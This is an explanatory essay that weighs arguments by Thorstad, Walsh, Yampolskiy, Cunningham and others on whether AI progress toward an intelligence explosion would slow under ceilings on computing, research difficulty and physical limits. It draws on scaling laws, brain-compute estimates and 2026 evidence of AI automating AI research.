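In the logistic equation, only lack of room slows growth. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, uses world population to show how wrong an extrapolated growth trend can be. In 1960 a well-known model fitted past population growth with a curve that reached infinity in 2026. The actual population in 2026 is a little over 8 billion, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that it would level off at about 11 billion by 2100. Growth slowed mainly because people had fewer children, not because the Earth ran out of room.

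Research can slow in a similar way, because each discovery may make the next one harder. For example, if dC/dt = r√C, a hundredfold increase in C cuts the percentage growth rate to a tenth of its earlier value, no matter how far away the ceiling is.

Growth can also be faster than exponential. If dC/dt = C² and C starts at 1, then C = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1. Bostrom used a model of this kind in 2014. According to Thorstad, intelligence in that model doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. A ceiling a million times above the starting level would stop intelligence from becoming infinite but would hardly delay the thousandfold increase. Knowing that a ceiling exists is therefore little help in predicting whether there will be an intelligence explosion before AI reaches it.

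### Computing and capability

All this concerns the amount of computing, which isn't the same as what an AI can do. A language model's error measures how badly it predicts the next word in text it hasn't seen. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2020 that this error falls as a power of training compute T:

error ∝ T^(−0.05).

Cutting the error by 10% takes about eight times the computing, and halving it takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much. The 2022 formula by Hoffmann and colleagues includes some unavoidable error, since nobody can predict text perfectly. Halving the rest takes about 90 times the computing under this formula. In both formulas, repeating the same percentage reduction multiplies the computing by the same factor again.

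A lower error doesn't translate directly into useful abilities, so the Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into a single score. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate from Epoch AI's data that the score rises by 6.5 points whenever training compute grows by a factor of e (2.72), or 4.5 points per doubling and 15 per tenfold increase. For comparison, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet of February 2025. A training run at the latency wall would use about 40,000 times the compute of the largest known run, which would add another 69 points if the relationship held that far.

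Thorstad treats this pattern as evidence against an intelligence explosion. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration, in which exponentially more computing brought at best linear gains. He also notes that the number of transistors on the best chips rose 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and doubts that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

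Thorstad is right that intelligence doesn't grow in proportion to hardware. But whether gains look linear depends on the scale, as Walsh points out in his own case against the singularity. In chess, a 400-point lead in Elo rating corresponds to odds of about ten to one, so a steady rise in rating means exponentially better odds against a fixed opponent. Thorstad asks for a plausible measure of ability that grows exponentially, and METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, now has one. It measures the length of the tasks AI systems can complete, based on how long they take skilled people. In 2025 it found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The measure covers certain kinds of task, mostly in software, and not intelligence in general.

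### If computing stopped growing

Cunningham and colleagues report that between 2019 and 2026 better algorithms cut the training compute needed to match the error of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, by a factor of 700.

We can use the index to estimate what a freeze on computing would do. If training compute grows fivefold and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the score rises by 6.5 × (ln 5 + ln 3), or about 17.6 points a year. If training compute stopped growing, algorithms alone would still add 7.1 points a year, so AI would improve at about 40% of its former rate.

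The real slowdown could be worse, because progress in algorithms may depend on growth in computing. A 2025 study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that efficiency had improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this risk with an extreme model in which capability is T multiplied by the smaller of A and T, where A is the quality of the algorithms. With T fixed, better algorithms help only until A reaches T. They also offer a more hopeful explanation of Gundlach's result, which is that researchers may have looked for algorithms that work well at large scale because they expected ever larger computers. With a fixed budget, they might have looked for different ones.

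Research uses a lot of computing too. In 2024, only about a tenth of OpenAI's computing for research and development went to final training runs, and most of the rest went to experiments. If computing stopped growing, researchers could run as many experiments as before, but if each discovery is harder than the last, they would need more to keep up the same pace.

### The human brain

The human brain runs on about 20 watts. In 2020 Joe Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, compared several ways of estimating how much computing power it would take to match the brain's abilities. He concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s was more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and that matching the brain was unlikely to require more than 10^21 FLOP/s.

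At 10^15 FLOP/s, the brain performs 5 × 10^13 FLOP/J, about seven times as many as a site full of Rubin GPUs. The CMOS limit is 24 times higher than the brain's efficiency, and Landauer's limit is about 700,000 times higher. Carlsmith's upper figure for the brain, 10^21 FLOP/s, is close to the physical limit. At body temperature, the brain's 20 watts can erase at most 6.7 × 10^21 bits a second, which allows about 7 × 10^20 FLOP/s at ten erasures per FLOP. The brain could reach 10^21 only if its operations erase fewer bits than that.

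The human brain weighs 1.4 kilograms, so no law of physics forbids human-level ability in a physical object. If machines never reach that level, the cause will be in engineering or software. Power isn't the obstacle either, since a one-gigawatt AI site uses as much power as 50 million brains. By Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's computation, the site's GPUs perform as many operations per second as 7 million brains.

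The brain doesn't show that present methods will lead to human-level AI, because nobody knows what algorithms it uses. It also doesn't show how far ability can rise above the human level. A million times the brain's computing power might support a far better mind, or it might support only a million minds like ours.

Walsh similarly argues that a dog wouldn't play chess however fast it thought. Going from faster thinking to better thinking is a large step, and the replies don't fully show how it would happen. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) cites Bostrom's suggestion that a machine might think up to a million times faster than a person, and Kaj Sotala's that it might also have better mental representations. Yampolskiy thinks a dog with thousands of years of training might learn chess, though he admits this is speculation. A more convincing answer is that people, unlike dogs, already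 do science. Many machines doing research at a human level, but much faster, could change the world without any of them being cleverer than a person.

### How far above us the limits are

Walsh sees no reason to think that the limit on intelligence is either close to the human level or far above it. He suggests that limits could come from the complexity of intelligence itself, as well as from the laws of physics. His example is Dunbar's number, an estimate that people can maintain between 100 and 250 stable relationships, based on how the size of primates' social groups relates to the size of their brains. This is an odd example, because the number increases with brain size and engineers can make computers bigger.

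Yampolskiy thinks the limits may be too distant to matter. He also suggests that physical constants might change over time, but there is no convincing evidence that they do. His more useful observation is that some tasks have a low ceiling. Researchers solved checkers in 2007, so a program can now play it perfectly, and more intelligence wouldn't improve its play. Such ceilings don't limit progress on other tasks.

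Researchers at Forethought agree that software improvement must slow as software approaches its limit, but they argue that the limit is probably far above the first AI systems able to automate AI research. They note that people were the first animals on Earth clever enough to do science, which doesn't make them the cleverest possible. Human abilities vary widely, and humanity still gains from larger numbers and more specialisation. They also point out that AI training uses more computation than human learning.

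These arguments make it unlikely that the ceiling is just above human level, even if Forethought's estimate of 12 orders of magnitude is uncertain.

Roberts asks how much the physical limit matters to what people hope or fear from AI. He lists powers that people might attribute to an AI with unlimited computing, such as answering any question, inventing new technologies, or simulating a person so exactly that the person can't tell the difference. He asks which of them would be possible with 10^37 GPUs, the number he gives as the limit before they would form a black hole, but not with 10^36. He doesn't name any, and says he doesn't know whether physics would prevent the more extreme ones. He doubts that the limit would stop AI from doing science, because people can do science without any GPUs.

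He concludes that physics rules out an infinitely powerful AI but probably makes no difference to AI as a technology, even an enormously transformative one. Money would run out long before computing reached his physical limit. Starting from a $100 million training cluster, spending can grow tenfold only six times before it equals the world's annual output, while the number of GPUs could grow tenfold 33 times from GPT-4's before reaching the limit.

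### Diminishing returns

Thorstad has a stronger case for an early slowdown, because it doesn't depend on absolute limits. He grants that AI might approach human intelligence, but rejects the claim that self-improving AI would then quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He calls that claim extraordinary, and thinks its supporters haven't provided the evidence it needs.

Much of Thorstad's argument rests on research becoming harder as the easiest discoveries are made. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research in the United States, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs. By the 2000s, it led to less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold, and Moore's law continued only because companies spent far more on research. Thorstad doesn't think AI researchers would avoid this decline, because the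 problems themselves are getting harder, whoever works on them.

He also points to bottlenecks. If AI speeds up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the remaining tenth, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Building chip factories and power stations takes time, which would delay the benefits of even a brilliant chip design.

The philosopher David Chalmers argued that a more intelligent designer produces a proportionally more intelligent system. His evidence was that Alan Turing, who was somewhat cleverer than the average person, helped to invent the computer, which the average person did not. Thorstad answers that this is one example from the beginning of computing, when discoveries were easiest. The example also confuses general intelligence with a talent for designing machines. Walsh thinks this confusion is one of the strongest objections to the singularity.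 In 2016 he noted that deep learning had become good at recognising speech but hadn't improved its own algorithms. Yampolskiy replies that a superintelligence would by definition be better than people at AI research too, but he can't show that further improvement would be possible.

Moore's law partly supports the view that progress can continue even as it gets harder. Chips improved exponentially for more than forty years while research on them became eighteen times less productive. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) argues that progress can even speed up when each improvement needs more work, if the amount of work done grows fast enough. The number of human researchers can't grow indefinitely, but AI could increase the amount of research as it improves. Whether that would be enough depends on how fast the amount of research grows compared with the work each improvement needs.

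### The feedback loop in numbers

Two of the authors of *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* explain in a note for METR (2026) that they avoid using "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term. Some people use it for any case of AI helping to improve AI, and others only for AI that improves itself without human help. Cunningham and colleagues ask instead whether progress would keep accelerating with a fixed number of researchers and a fixed amount of computing. That is also the right question to ask about a ceiling on computing. Their condition is

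return to research × research effort gained per point × 6.5 > 1.

Points are measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the return is about 1. Each extra point must therefore raise research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15%.

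Suppose algorithms become twice as efficient, which raises an AI's score by 4.5 points. Research has also become harder, so the next doubling needs twice the effort to arrive as quickly. If each point adds 15% to research effort, compounded, the 4.5-point gain almost doubles the effort. Progress accelerates if a point adds more than about 15% and slows if it adds less.

Cunningham and colleagues put the actual figure at about 9%. In a survey for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, staff said that AI had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8 works out to 9% per point. At that rate, doubling efficiency would increase research effort by only about half. If computing power then stopped growing, AI would keep improving, but more and more slowly.

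The estimate is very rough, as Cunningham and colleagues say. Staff probably overstate their gains, and human labour is only part of research effort, so 9% could be much too high. But the 9% is an average, and each further point seems to bring a larger benefit. If the last 4.5 of the 16 points accounted for a doubling of productivity, the loop would already be at the threshold.

The threshold is just as uncertain. One estimate from 2026 has algorithms improving tenfold a year instead of threefold. With research effort still tripling each year, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold about 7%, which is less than 9%. But if the true gain in productivity were twofold, each point would add only 4%, and the loop would fall short of even the lower threshold. So the calculation can't be used to determine whether AI would keep progressing at full speed if computing were frozen.

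Even a loop that passes the test may later fall below the threshold. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, AI can make it at most twice as fast. If training has two equally costly stages and AI makes one of them a thousand times cheaper, the total cost falls only by about half. Cunningham and colleagues expect such cases to produce bursts of growth that fade. They also think AI could improve quickly at tasks where a computer can easily check the result, such as mathematics and code, while other abilities improve slowly for lack of data.

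### Evidence from 2026

AI now does a large part of the routine work of AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how its staff went from writing all their code by hand to using chatbots for short pieces and then agents for whole files. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Claude writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before the preview of its coding agent. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the amount of code each Anthropic engineer adds per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.

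OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. The programmer Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on these agents rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. He guesses that the steepest part of the rise began when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

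These figures measure how much researchers use AI, but more code and spending don't necessarily mean more discoveries. Self-reports aren't reliable. In a controlled trial METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had been faster. The tools have improved a lot since then. In METR's 2026 survey, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, well below the fourfold gain Anthropic's staff reported.

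Evidence about judgement is scarcer and perhaps more important. Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of its staff. Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025. Anthropic ran the comparison itself, so an outside test would be stronger evidence.

Forecasters disagree about where this leads. In August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20%, and experienced forecasters 8%, that growth in effective compute would triple in speed by 2029. In May 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of an AI able to build its own successor by the end of 2028 at 60%. These forecasts are of different events, since an AI could build its successor without any acceleration. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden expect a substantial burst of progress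 that falls short of the most extreme predictions, though they call their analysis speculative. The note for METR considers several bottlenecks that could cut an acceleration short, but doesn't find overwhelming evidence for any of them and doesn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The historical record is a poor guide to how AI would progress under a ceiling, because computing has never stopped growing. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* reports that the world's stock of AI computing has doubled every seven months since 2022. A 2025 attempt to estimate how well extra researchers can make up for a lack of computing was inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues propose a direct experiment in which a company gives research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing and compares their progress. A cheaper alternative would be to ask managers how much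 faster their teams would work with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.
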